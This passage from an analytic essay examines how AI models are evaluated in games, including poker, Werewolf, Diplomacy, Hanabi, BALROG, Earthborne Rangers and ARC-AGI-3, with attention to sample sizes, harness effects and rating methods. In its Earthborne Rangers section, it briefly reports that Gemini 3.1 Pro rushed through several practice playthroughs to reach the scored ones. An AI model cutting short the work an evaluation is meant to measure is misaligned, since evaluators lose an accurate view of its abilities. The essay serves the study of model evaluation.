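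They also give the language models almost no chance to model their opponents. The prompt contains only the actions of the current hand, so a model cannot see how its opponent played the previous thousand hands. That history would help little anyway, because a near-equilibrium opponent has few habits worth exploiting. Poker play did improve from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3, but this is evidence that the models make fewer errors, not that they read opponents better.

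### How many hands a small edge needs

Poker results are so noisy that even large samples can mislead. GPT-5.4 at extra high effort finished its 5,000 hands ahead of the GTO Wizard program by 29 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead by 21, but both had losing results after the adjustment for luck.

The standard deviations in the table make it possible to estimate how many hands a test needs. If s is the standard deviation after 5,000 hands, an edge of d reaches two standard errors after

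`n = 5,000 × (2s / d)²`

hands. With GPT-5.3's value of 3.04, an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands takes about 7,400 hands to establish, and an edge of 1 takes about 185,000. These figures assume the luck adjustment, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. Without it, the same edges would take about 74,000 and 1.85 million hands.

For comparison, the 2017 match between professionals and Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, was planned for 120,000 hands (Fortune, 2017). By the same estimate, an unadjusted match of that length could establish an edge of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands.

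Comparing two language models takes more hands because both results are uncertain. GPT-5.3 did 2.1 big blinds better at extra high effort than at high effort. To establish a difference of that size, it would have to play about 106,000 hands at each setting, even with the luck adjustment. Provost and colleagues paid $1,041 for 5,000 hands at extra high effort and $288 for the same number at high effort, so the comparison would cost about $28,000.

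Public tournaments fall far short of this. In late 2025, nine language models played a cash tournament on PokerBattle.ai. OpenAI's o3 won "by playing the most consistent game", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. SweetSoftPillow's post *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists profits of $36,691 for o3 and $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 3,799 hands each. The difference of about 80 cents a hand, in a game where each player started with $100,000, is too small to show that o3 was the better player.

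The same figures show how much a poker result depends on the other players. Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, and the top three players won a combined $99,128. They may not have taken all of it from Llama 4, but there would have been much less to win without such a weak opponent.

### Poker among language models

Language models that play many hands against one another have a chance to learn their opponents' habits. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) put 17 models at ten-player tables for a total of 20,000 hands. A game lasted 100 hands, chips carried over from hand to hand, and the record of play could exceed 100,000 tokens.

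The models played differently from one another. After the first three public cards, Grok 4.1 Fast bet or raised in 57.2% of its decisions, while the Gemini models were much more cautious. Llama 4 Maverick played many hands, seldom raised and often folded after putting chips in. A model that noticed this could bluff Llama 4 Maverick more often, but readers can't tell from a high rating whether a model did so or just played its own cards well.

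Vals AI published one model's reasoning for a hand in which it held two aces and won 467 chips. The reasoning describes Grok 4 as aggressive because it had just raised, but doesn't mention how Grok 4 or anyone else played in earlier hands. This is a single example, though it fits what Provost and colleagues found in their models' play. The models seemed to reason about one hand at a time and not to consider the full range of cards an opponent might hold.

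In this test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 placed seven positions below GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 then took first place with a rating of 1132. The same releases moved in the opposite direction on the independent chess list. Chance may explain some of these changes. Vals AI warns that a model could finish first with one seating plan and go out early with another. It reduced this problem by replaying the same shuffles with the players in different seats, but the size of GPT-5.1's fall is still uncertain.

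A ten-player table also has no simple equilibrium value to beat, because an equilibrium is much harder to find with many players and following one no longer guarantees breaking even. A tester would instead have to compare a model's results with and without the record of earlier hands.

*Poker Arena*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests how memory affects the play of seven leading models. The models play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands, with separate memories for the current hand, the session and earlier sessions. The researchers then remove parts of the memory. If a model wins more against the same opponents with its notes on past sessions than without them, the most likely reason is that it has learned about those opponents.

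Kelly says that part of the challenge in Kaggle Game Arena's two-player poker is inferring an opponent's cards and adapting to its style. The top eight models began a knockout on 2 February 2026, with the final and full leaderboard due on 4 February. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led "all rankings", but Kelly's announcement named them as leaders only in chess and Werewolf.

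The ranking is based on far more hands than the knockout could provide. The poker professional Liv Boeree gave the total as 900,000 in the title of an interview, which *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026) reproduces. That would be about 32,000 hands for each of the 28 possible pairings of eight models, if they were spread evenly. Judging by GPT-5.3's standard deviation, a sample of that size could establish an edge of about 8 big blinds per 100 hands without a luck adjustment. That would be enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank the leaders reliably.

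### Werewolf and hidden roles

Success in Werewolf depends almost entirely on other players, since there are no cards to misread. In the version used by *Werewolf Arena* (2024), two werewolves face four ordinary villagers, a doctor and a seer. Traditionally, the doctor can protect a player at night and the seer can learn a player's true role.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard of 22 January 2026. According to Kelly, the models could spot inconsistencies between a player's claims and votes, then use them to win over teammates. Comparing a player's claims with their votes is opponent modelling in the strict sense, but Kelly doesn't report how often the models did this or how often it changed a result. A single leaderboard also can't show a trend.

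The leaderboard ranks models by an "equilibrium rating", for which Kelly gives no formula. *Reevaluating open-ended evaluation of large language models*, for example, proposes a rating of this kind as an alternative to Elo, though Kaggle's version may differ. Such ratings generally treat the choice of a model as a game in its own right and weight each opponent by its share in that game's equilibrium.

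If model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, each scores 50% against the others. Adding an exact copy of C lowers A's average to 33% and raises B's to 67%, although neither model has changed. An equilibrium rating avoids this by giving A and B a weight of one third each and splitting the remaining third between C and its copy, so that all the models score 50% again. Such cycles are more likely in games of bluff and persuasion than in chess, because a style that fools one player may not fool another.

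In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) argues that ordinary Werewolf is too easy a test of reasoning about other players. All suspicious behaviour points towards one hidden side, so a model can do well by recognising suspicious language without thinking about what the players want. Mittal added a Jester, who wins by being voted out, so suspicious behaviour may come from a werewolf trying to hide or a Jester trying to attract votes.

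The three models tested were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Over 60 games, the Jester won 60–70% of the time and the werewolves never won more than 20%. When GPT-4.1 played the werewolves, they voted the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of games. In ordinary Werewolf, werewolves benefit when a suspicious player from outside their team is voted out, but here the same habit made the Jester win.

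If Mittal divided the 60 games evenly among the three models, with the Jester's ability to learn from earlier games on and off, each combination had only ten games. A 65% rate would then have a standard error of about 15 points, so differences between the models could easily be due to chance. The Jester's overall success is harder to attribute to chance, and is good evidence that these models, which are older or do little reasoning before they answer, failed to work out what the Jester wanted. Reasoning models might do better.

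The Jester test also measures only part of opponent modelling. A player can work out from the rules alone that a Jester wants votes, but it would have to watch a particular opponent over several rounds to learn that the opponent lies whenever it speaks first.

### TextArena's skill scores

TextArena gives each model a score for "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and want, which seems to measure opponent modelling directly. Guertler and colleagues tag each game with up to five of ten skills and weight each tag. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games with that tag.

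Kuhn poker, a three-card game, is tagged with strategic planning, theory of mind, bluffing and uncertainty estimation. A model that memorised the game's known equilibrium strategy would improve its ratings for all four skills without learning anything about its opponents. The tags therefore describe what the designers think a game requires. A high theory-of-mind score shows that a model does well at the games with that tag, but not how it does so.

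Guertler and colleagues compare leading models with "Humanity", which pools human players into one, on all ten skills. They scale each skill separately, so a model that scores higher in bluffing than in memory may not be better at bluffing. The ratings also depend on how well a model understands the format. Some reasoning models revealed their own cards or roles during play, which would ruin a bluff however well the model understood its opponent.

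Later in 2025, IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet first in the overall ranking with a TrueSkill rating of 29.6, followed by Qwen-Max at 28.1 and Gemini 2.0 at 27.5. (IBM Research credits Qwen-Max to DeepSeek, but Alibaba makes it.) By then, 216 models had played more than 100,000 games. All the models start at 25, so the leaders had not moved far. With the standard TrueSkill settings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would beat Gemini 2.0 about 64% of the time in a two-player game without draws.

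Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from 2024, held first place on TextArena when reasoning models were already common. The ranking is weak evidence, because models enter at different times and play different mixtures of games, but it gives no sign that reasoning helped as much across TextArena's games as it did in chess.

### Diplomacy and Hanabi

Yao and colleagues compared reasoning models and chat models more directly by having them play Diplomacy with and without negotiation. In Diplomacy, players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for supply centres, which support their armies and fleets. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Attacks often need another player's help, so players normally spend much of the game making and breaking agreements.

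In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the game with four language-model players, once with messages between players and once without. The table shows how many supply centres each model held at the end, how often other players accepted its proposals, and how many peaceful messages it sent for each hostile one.

| Model | Type | Centres without talk | Centres with talk | Proposals accepted | Peaceful messages per hostile one |
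|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reasoning | 17 | 10 | 67% | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 15 | 11 | 48% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 16 | 16 | 42% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 15 | 17 | 37% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat | 7 | 8 | 44% | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chat | 0 | 5 | 41% | 0.8 |

In Diplomacy games without talk, the reasoning models averaged 16 supply centres and the chat models 7.3. With talk, the averages were 12.3 and 10, so most of the reasoning models' lead disappeared. In the same study's chess games, o1-preview was rated 140 points above GPT-4o, which corresponds to an expected score of about 69% against it. In Diplomacy, the two were level without talk, but with talk GPT-4o finished six centres ahead. At least among these early models, reasoning models therefore had less of an advantage in negotiation than in chess.

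With negotiation, o1 may have taken fewer centres because it was by far the most peaceful negotiator. DeepSeek-R1, which sent about as many hostile messages as peaceful ones, did no worse with negotiation than without it. Peaceful play is a simpler explanation than Yao and colleagues' suggestion that social interaction disrupts the planning of models like o1. If o1's planning had broken down, more of its orders should have failed, but in their figures its ordinary moves succeeded 85% of the time with negotiation, up from 70%, and its attacks 83% of the time, up from 44%.

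Peacefulness does not explain every result, since o1-preview was less peaceful than GPT-4o and still lost ground. The figures on messages come from games with six players, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the messages. Yao and colleagues left Diplomacy out of their overall score because few models played it well. They report no margins of error for their main results, and a difference of a few centres could easily be due to chance.

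The negotiation figures are a reason for testers not to treat fluent talk as opponent modelling. Other players accepted o1's proposals most often, yet o1 lost the most centres when players could talk. Claude 3.5 Haiku referred to other players' intentions more than any other model and finished with the fewest centres.

Results differ in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A good player considers why a partner chose a particular hint, which requires modelling the partner without free conversation. Out of a maximum of 25 points, o1 averaged 15.1 and GPT-4o 5.2 across games with two to five players. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 11.6, but o3-mini, another reasoning model, averaged 8.3, the same as the chat model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

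Reasoning can therefore help a lot when a model has to infer what another player knows. The disappointing results in Diplomacy may have more to do with how the models negotiate. But even o1 scored below the 25th percentile of 54,977 human games of Hanabi. The newest models in these experiments date from January 2025, before the largest gains in chess.

### Comparing releases

Poker against the GTO Wizard program is the only test here that covers a fairly long series of model releases with a fixed opponent and usable margins of error. Results have improved greatly since GPT-4, with no clear change between the latest releases. However, the program has no habits for the models to learn and does not exploit theirs, so these results barely test opponent modelling.

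Chess ratings are a poor substitute for poker results. At high effort, Gemini 3 Pro's chess rating was more than 1,600 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while its poker result was better by 9 big blinds per 100 hands, or 1.5 standard errors. Claude Opus 4.6 did about 10 big blinds per 100 hands better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a little over two standard errors, although its chess rating was about 1,000 points lower. Provost and colleagues give no effort setting for these models, so part of the mismatch may come from how long each one reasoned.

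The Werewolf and Diplomacy results do not follow any developer's successive releases against the same opponents. TextArena's ratings come from a changing pool of opponents. In Vals AI's poker ranking, releases do not rise or fall steadily, and the ranking does not show which differences are larger than chance would produce. These results therefore do not show whether opponent modelling improved or worsened across releases.

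The cost of testing is not the main obstacle. Establishing an improvement of 0.05 points a round between successive releases would take about 2,200 rounds per release against the biased rock-paper-scissors opponent described earlier. That is a small fraction of the hands needed for a close comparison in poker, and each round needs only a one-word answer. The tester would have to show the model its earlier rounds, change the opponent's habit without warning, and use the same sequence of opponents for every release.

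## Long games with many decisions

In rock-paper-scissors, a model answers each round with one word and loses a point or two if it chooses badly. An adventure game can require thousands of decisions, and the damage from a bad one may not appear until hours later.

In tests of models, a game counts as long if it has four features. It requires many decisions, and early choices limit later ones. Some consequences arrive long after the choices that caused them. The game produces more history than fits in the model's context window. A player can also do better by using lessons from earlier attempts.

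Even a very long chess game, which has linked decisions and late consequences, requires little memory. The current position contains nearly everything a player needs to know about the past, and the chess tests carry nothing over from one game to the next. In a dungeon game, the model may need to remember a staircase it saw 500 turns ago. In a board game it plays ten times, it may need to remember why its last attempt failed. Small errors add up in any game with many moves, but games like these also require the model to decide what to remember.

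### The six environments of BALROG

BabyAI is the shortest of the BALROG environments and NetHack is by far the longest. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. TextWorld is a set of text adventures in which the player looks for a treasure or a coin, or cooks from a recipe. In Baba Is AI, the rules of each puzzle appear on the board as words, which the player pushes around to change the rules. MiniHack consists of short tasks built from parts of NetHack, such as mazes, fights in corridors and boulder puzzles. A program generates new versions of these games, so a model is unlikely to play the same version twice.

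In November 2024, Paglieri and colleagues published the results below for models that received written descriptions of the game. The turn counts show only the order of magnitude.

| Environment | Turns needed | Score for one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 10 | 0 or 100 | 68.0% | 77.6% | 77.6% (GPT-4o) |
| TextWorld | 100 | Share of subtasks | 42.1% | 39.3% | 42.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
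| Baba Is AI | 100 | 0 or 100 | 37.5% | 33.7% | 43.9% (Llama 3.2 90B) |
| MiniHack | 100 | 0 or 100 | 15.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Crafter | 1,000 | Share of 22 milestones | 32.7% | 33.1% | 33.1% (GPT-4o) |
| NetHack | 10,000 to 100,000 | Based on human games | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.6% (o1-preview) |

The overall scores were 32.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32.3% for GPT-4o. Each environment counts for a sixth of the total, whatever its length, so the overall score can rise a lot without any improvement on the 2024 results in NetHack, the longest game. Solving every BabyAI task would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score by 5.3 points, with no improvement in the longer games. A model with perfect results in the other five environments and a zero in NetHack would score 83.3%.

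Partial credit also makes some environments look easier than others. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, scored 12.7% in Crafter, or nearly three of the 22 milestones, and GPT-4o reached about seven. Models could gather wood, find water and fight, but they did not learn to build a shelter against the monsters that come at night. MiniHack gives no partial credit. No model solved any of its boulder puzzles, where a careless move can't be undone because the player can't retrieve a boulder from a corner.

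Both Gemini models scored zero on TextWorld because Google's service rejected the prompts as unsafe. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 25.2% over the other five environments, compared with its official overall score of 21.0%.

The harness also limits what a model can remember, because it provides only the last 16 observations and the model returns only its next action. In TextWorld's coin search, which GPT-4o completed once in 20 attempts, the shortest route to the coin is 20 steps through a house of 40 rooms. Even on that route, the first room drops out of the model's record before it reaches the coin. Paglieri and colleagues report that models wandered aimlessly and went back to rooms they had already searched. A model can hardly avoid a room that is no longer in its record, though they treat this behavior as a weakness in exploration. In a NetHack game of 10,000 turns, 16 observations cover less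 than 0.2% of play.

BALROG penalizes invalid replies less than chess does. If a model gives an impossible command, the harness returns an error message, carries out a default action such as doing nothing, and continues, so a model that makes a formatting error loses a turn but seldom the whole game.

### What a point in NetHack is worth

Winning scores in NetHack's own scoring system can range from a few hundred thousand points to several million. Paglieri and colleagues replaced it with a measure based on records of human games. For each dungeon level and each experience level (the strength of the player's character), they calculated how often people who reached it went on to win. A player starts at 0% and gets 100% for winning. In between, the player's score is the higher of the percentages for the dungeon level and experience level reached.

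A score of 2% therefore does not mean that the model explored 2% of the dungeon. The study's best run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro with images, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Gemini averaged 0.48% in that mode, with a standard error of the same size. The two can be equal only if exactly one run scored above zero, so the best of the five runs must have scored about 2.4%. GPT-4o's text-only result has the same pattern, so four of its five games recorded no progress.

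Few people who reach the early levels go on to win, so a model can improve considerably there while its score rises very little. If the model kept improving at the same steady rate, its score could rise suddenly once it reached levels from which people often win. The measure can also overstate a model's ability, because people who reach a deep level have usually prepared for it, whereas a model could hurry down the stairs with a weak character and receive the same score.

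Because o1-preview was expensive, Paglieri and colleagues tested it only on NetHack. It averaged 1.57%, nearly three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.58%, which they call a notable improvement. The difference is only 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that reasoning helped.

When Paglieri and colleagues asked the models separately, most recognised that eating rotten food is dangerous and that climbing the stairs from the first level ends the game. In play, models often ate rotten food and climbed those stairs anyway, and GPT-4o frequently died from the food. Lack of knowledge about the game was therefore not the main problem. The models had to choose an action straight away, without first writing out what they knew, so a model that reasons before it acts may make better use of its knowledge.

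The BALROG leaderboard accepts both new models run with the standard prompt and new "agentic strategies", which change the prompting or memory around an existing model. A higher NetHack score from a better agent loop is a result for the loop and the model together, so the difference from o1-preview's 1.6% can't be credited to the model alone. Scores are also hard to compare because they come from few attempts. Epoch AI reports 5 to 25 per task, and the original NetHack results are at the bottom of that range.

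### Ten attempts at one board game

The Earthborne Rangers test measures whether a model learns from failure. The model gets ten attempts at the five-day opening segment, and only the last two count, so it can use the first eight to experiment and write notes. NetHack attempts in BALROG are independent of one another, so they don't test this.

When the test began in July 2026, the models did not improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) followed Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an experienced human had achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher from the start than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, their predecessors from the year before, but did not learn any faster. The estimates were rough, and GPT-5.2 was plausibly about as good as GPT-5.5.

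Much of the models' weakness came from one mechanism. A player builds a deck of 24 cards before the game, and a day ends when the deck runs out. Enemies and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the top of the deck. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula in which the player also uses up one card per round in the ordinary way:

`rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)`

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
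|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15.0 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |

The two models had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives. They often pursued an objective without first dealing with the creatures around them, and they left useful cards unplayed. The effect of each careless round appears only later, when the day ends early.

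The models also experimented too little with their decks. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Players choose among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic types. Nobody could try all 32 in eight attempts, but the models used a single type in at least half of their practice games, and some never changed. Newer models were no better, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8. In one long run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted some of its practice by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones.

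Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With it, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained well below the expert. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, and the models also had trouble acting on good advice. A later guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps, had a larger effect.

### Learning from notes

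A rising score across ten attempts could come from learning or from chance. To measure learning more directly, Epoch AI also gives the same model a shorter run of only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible from the start. The learning score is the better score from the last two playthroughs of the long run minus the better score from the short run. Luck inflates both figures about equally because each is the better of two attempts. A model can still learn something from its first playthrough in the short run, so the measure slightly understates learning.

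In July, the learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives (nearly a quarter of the total) with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models were gaining two to three. Epoch AI gives the Opus 5.5 figure for only one experimental setting, so its gain may differ in others. Even so, the July report's conclusion that models do not improve at this game with practice no longer holds for the newest models. The gain of two to three objectives is also close to what the July models got from the first strategy guide, but the newer models get it from notes they write themselves.

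The models seem to learn mostly in the early playthroughs. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra attempts had too little effect to justify their cost. The auditors at Generality Labs suggest one reason. They found that models in the July test left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They proposed having the harness force the models to reorganise their notes at intervals. Epoch AI declined, arguing that keeping notes in order is part of the ability being tested. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the models might learn more with extra help than their scores show.

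Keeping more of the history in context did not reliably help. In August, Epoch AI ran five models twice, once with the text condensed when it reached 250,000 tokens and once with it condensed at about 90% of each model's context window. The table shows how the lower limit changed the results.

| Model | Change in score at 250,000 tokens | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
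| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

GPT-5.5 played better when the harness condensed its record sooner, perhaps because the long text distracted it. Of the five models, only Claude Fable 5 benefited from the longer record. For a time, Epoch AI reported the better of the two results for each model, which gave each a fair chance but raised scores slightly. This setting, though unrelated to the game, changed GPT-5.5's score by almost as much as the first strategy guide changed any model's, so a difference of two or three objectives between releases means little unless the settings match.

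### People at the same table

In July and August 2026, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game and had them play through a text interface under nearly the same conditions as the models. Two dropped out early. The other 13 had up to 60 paid hours, and each could declare in advance that their next two playthroughs would be scored. A bonus for reaching 10 objectives was labeled "better than AI", which indicates that the models of that summer completed fewer than 10 of the 21 objectives. The best participant completed all 21.

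In September, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's reports. It did this by exploiting a single overpowered card that let it avoid most of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how much it could do, and the best human player had also relied on it.

Epoch AI now bans the card because it wants to measure learning across the whole game, not the discovery of "one weird trick". The ban is sensible, but finding the trick was good strategy, since players of long games often win by noticing that one rule makes several others irrelevant. Astra's perfect scores are good evidence that it can make such discoveries, but weaker evidence that it plays carefully from round to round. In tests on several other leading models, removing the card had no significant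 effect, so their older scores should still be usable.

Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has reported that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. The human results come from 13 fairly motivated people in the personal and professional networks of the test's designers. Human learning scores are not directly comparable with the models' because a person can't begin the game twice as a novice. Epoch AI instead calculates a person's learning score by subtracting the result of their first two playthroughs from that of their last two. People knew that their early games didn't count, which may have lowered their results in those games, although the records show that they made an earnest effort.

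### Slay the Spire

A second card game, Slay the Spire 2, came out in March 2026 and provides results at different levels of difficulty. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* explains that the player fights a series of increasingly difficult enemies. In each battle, the player draws a hand of cards and spends limited energy to play them. Between battles, the player chooses a route on a branching map, adds cards to the deck and picks up items that change how the deck works. A player who dies starts again from the beginning.

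Card choices make this a long game, because a card that helps in the next fight may weaken the deck for a later one, and the player discovers this only after many more decisions. The original game was very popular, so models may have learned advice about it from their training text. When the sequel came out, there was little such advice about its new characters, cards and events.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported rapid improvement on a test that uses both games. Months earlier, leading models could barely beat Slay the Spire. By October they won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest, so results from the easiest setting alone would overstate their skill. The harder settings leave room to measure improvement in future models, which BALROG's shorter environments may not.

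### One model under two harnesses

The effect of the harness is easiest to measure in ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the same model under two harnesses. These puzzle games come without instructions. They are shorter than NetHack, but what a player learns on one level usually matters on the next.

With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to keep, and the harness returns them to it during the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores and the total cost of each run.

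| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

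Memory helped more than additional reasoning. With no reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping more of the conversation itself.

Under the Standard harness, higher effort settings mostly raised the score, although low effort did much worse than none, for unknown reasons. Under the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, partly because the scores could not rise any further.

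Under the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost about half as much as its run with no reasoning, whereas in chess more thinking made a game more expensive. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually finishes about as efficiently as a person, so a model that thinks harder at the start may save money by making fewer useless moves later. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

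The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness as well as the model. Leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 5 later reached about 30%, and Astra reached 62.7% with the Standard harness, a gain of about 32 points over Opus 5. Moving Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter, at the same maximum effort, added 36 points, so the choice of harness mattered at least as much as the difference between two of the strongest models of 2026.

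OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure, 99.9%. The software vendor Vellum repeats the announcement's comparison with Opus 5 at 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. Astra's 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter, while Opus 5's 30.2% was its baseline before anyone added a special agent system. Comparing Opus 5 with Astra's 62.7% would be fairer. Vellum also suspected that another outlet's figure of 98.6% for Astra came from a different configuration. ARC Prize's results confirm this, since 98.6% is the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort.

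Opus 5 seems to have had similar unused ability. According to the newsletter *Welcome to August 23, 2026* (2026), an agent system built by Nvidia raised the model's score from 30% to 100%, covering all 183 levels. This is a second-hand report of a company's result on its own system, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's comparison. If it is correct, two models that score 32 points apart under the Standard harness both reach the maximum with better support, and the test can no longer distinguish them.

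ARC Prize's comparison with people also depends on the harness. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average when it ran with the Provider Adapter. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up or failed. About 500 members of the public took part, and they were not selected for skill at puzzles.

In a third arrangement, Astra could write and run its own programs. For one maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and finally one to check those predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools and no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its programs.

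### What a score with tools measures

No harness is entirely neutral. A plain one favours models that keep good notes without help, while scores from a developer's own system also reflect the engineering around the model. ARC Prize publishes both kinds of result and labels them separately. For Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI instead kept each developer's own method of condensing text because customers would normally use it, although its auditors had suggested using the same method for every model. The leaderboard therefore compares models together with part of their developers' software.

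In September, Epoch AI added a setup in which a lead agent can pass games to up to four subagents, which may play at the same time. Single models tended to repeat the same approach, and Epoch AI wanted to see whether several agents would explore more strategies. The leaderboard still uses the single-agent results, so scores remain comparable across model releases.

Text adventures are smaller examples. *TextQuests*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, recommends these games because they require "sustained, self-directed reasoning over a long and growing context" and are easy to score. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* describes a private dungeon that no model had finished before Claude Opus 5. The harness made the model state what it hoped to learn before each action and then revise, reject or confirm its hypotheses. It also kept a map of causes and effects and a log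 of past actions.

The tester had changed the harness the night before, which may partly explain Opus 5's success. Claude Fable 5 had already worked out the dungeon's rotating room in two of three trials, which suggests that the models had been close to succeeding for some time. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, the tester would have to run Fable 5 with the new harness and Opus 5 with the old one.

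A spending limit can affect a ranking as much as tools do. *GLM 5.2 playing text adventures* compares models on a fixed budget and adjusts for the difficulty of each game. Gemini 3 Flash earned just over eight achievements in a typical attempt, GLM 5.2 earned 15% fewer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned about 30% fewer. The Gemini Flash series therefore improved from version 2.5 to version 3 under the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did much worse than the leaders, which the paper attributes to their price. In a long game, an expensive model may reach the spending limit while it is still playing well.

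### Pokémon and the part played by vision

In 2025 and 2026, Pokémon games became a popular way to demonstrate how models play long games, with Claude and Gemini models among the players. The player navigates towns and caves, collects creatures and trains them over the long term for turn-based battles. Many people know from childhood how hard each of these tasks is. One reader, commenting on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, gives this familiarity as a reason to watch the runs but concedes that they lack statistical power. A single playthrough is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed.

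Another comment there contrasts Claude Opus 4.5's play with its work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and names vision as a major factor. Programming tasks reach the model as text, whereas Pokémon is made of pictures. A model that can't tell a door from a wall may walk in circles even if it plans well. A harness that reads the player's location from the game's memory and supplies a written map removes that obstacle, so the run tests planning more than vision. Pokémon runs are therefore comparable only if the models received the same kind of information.

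BALROG tested models with and without images in the five of its environments that can supply an image along with the written description. Adding the image lowered GPT-4o's average score from 30.9% to 22.6%, a fall of about four standard errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 30.8% to 35.5%, which is within the range of chance. This left Claude 13 points ahead with images, though the two models had scored almost the same on text alone.
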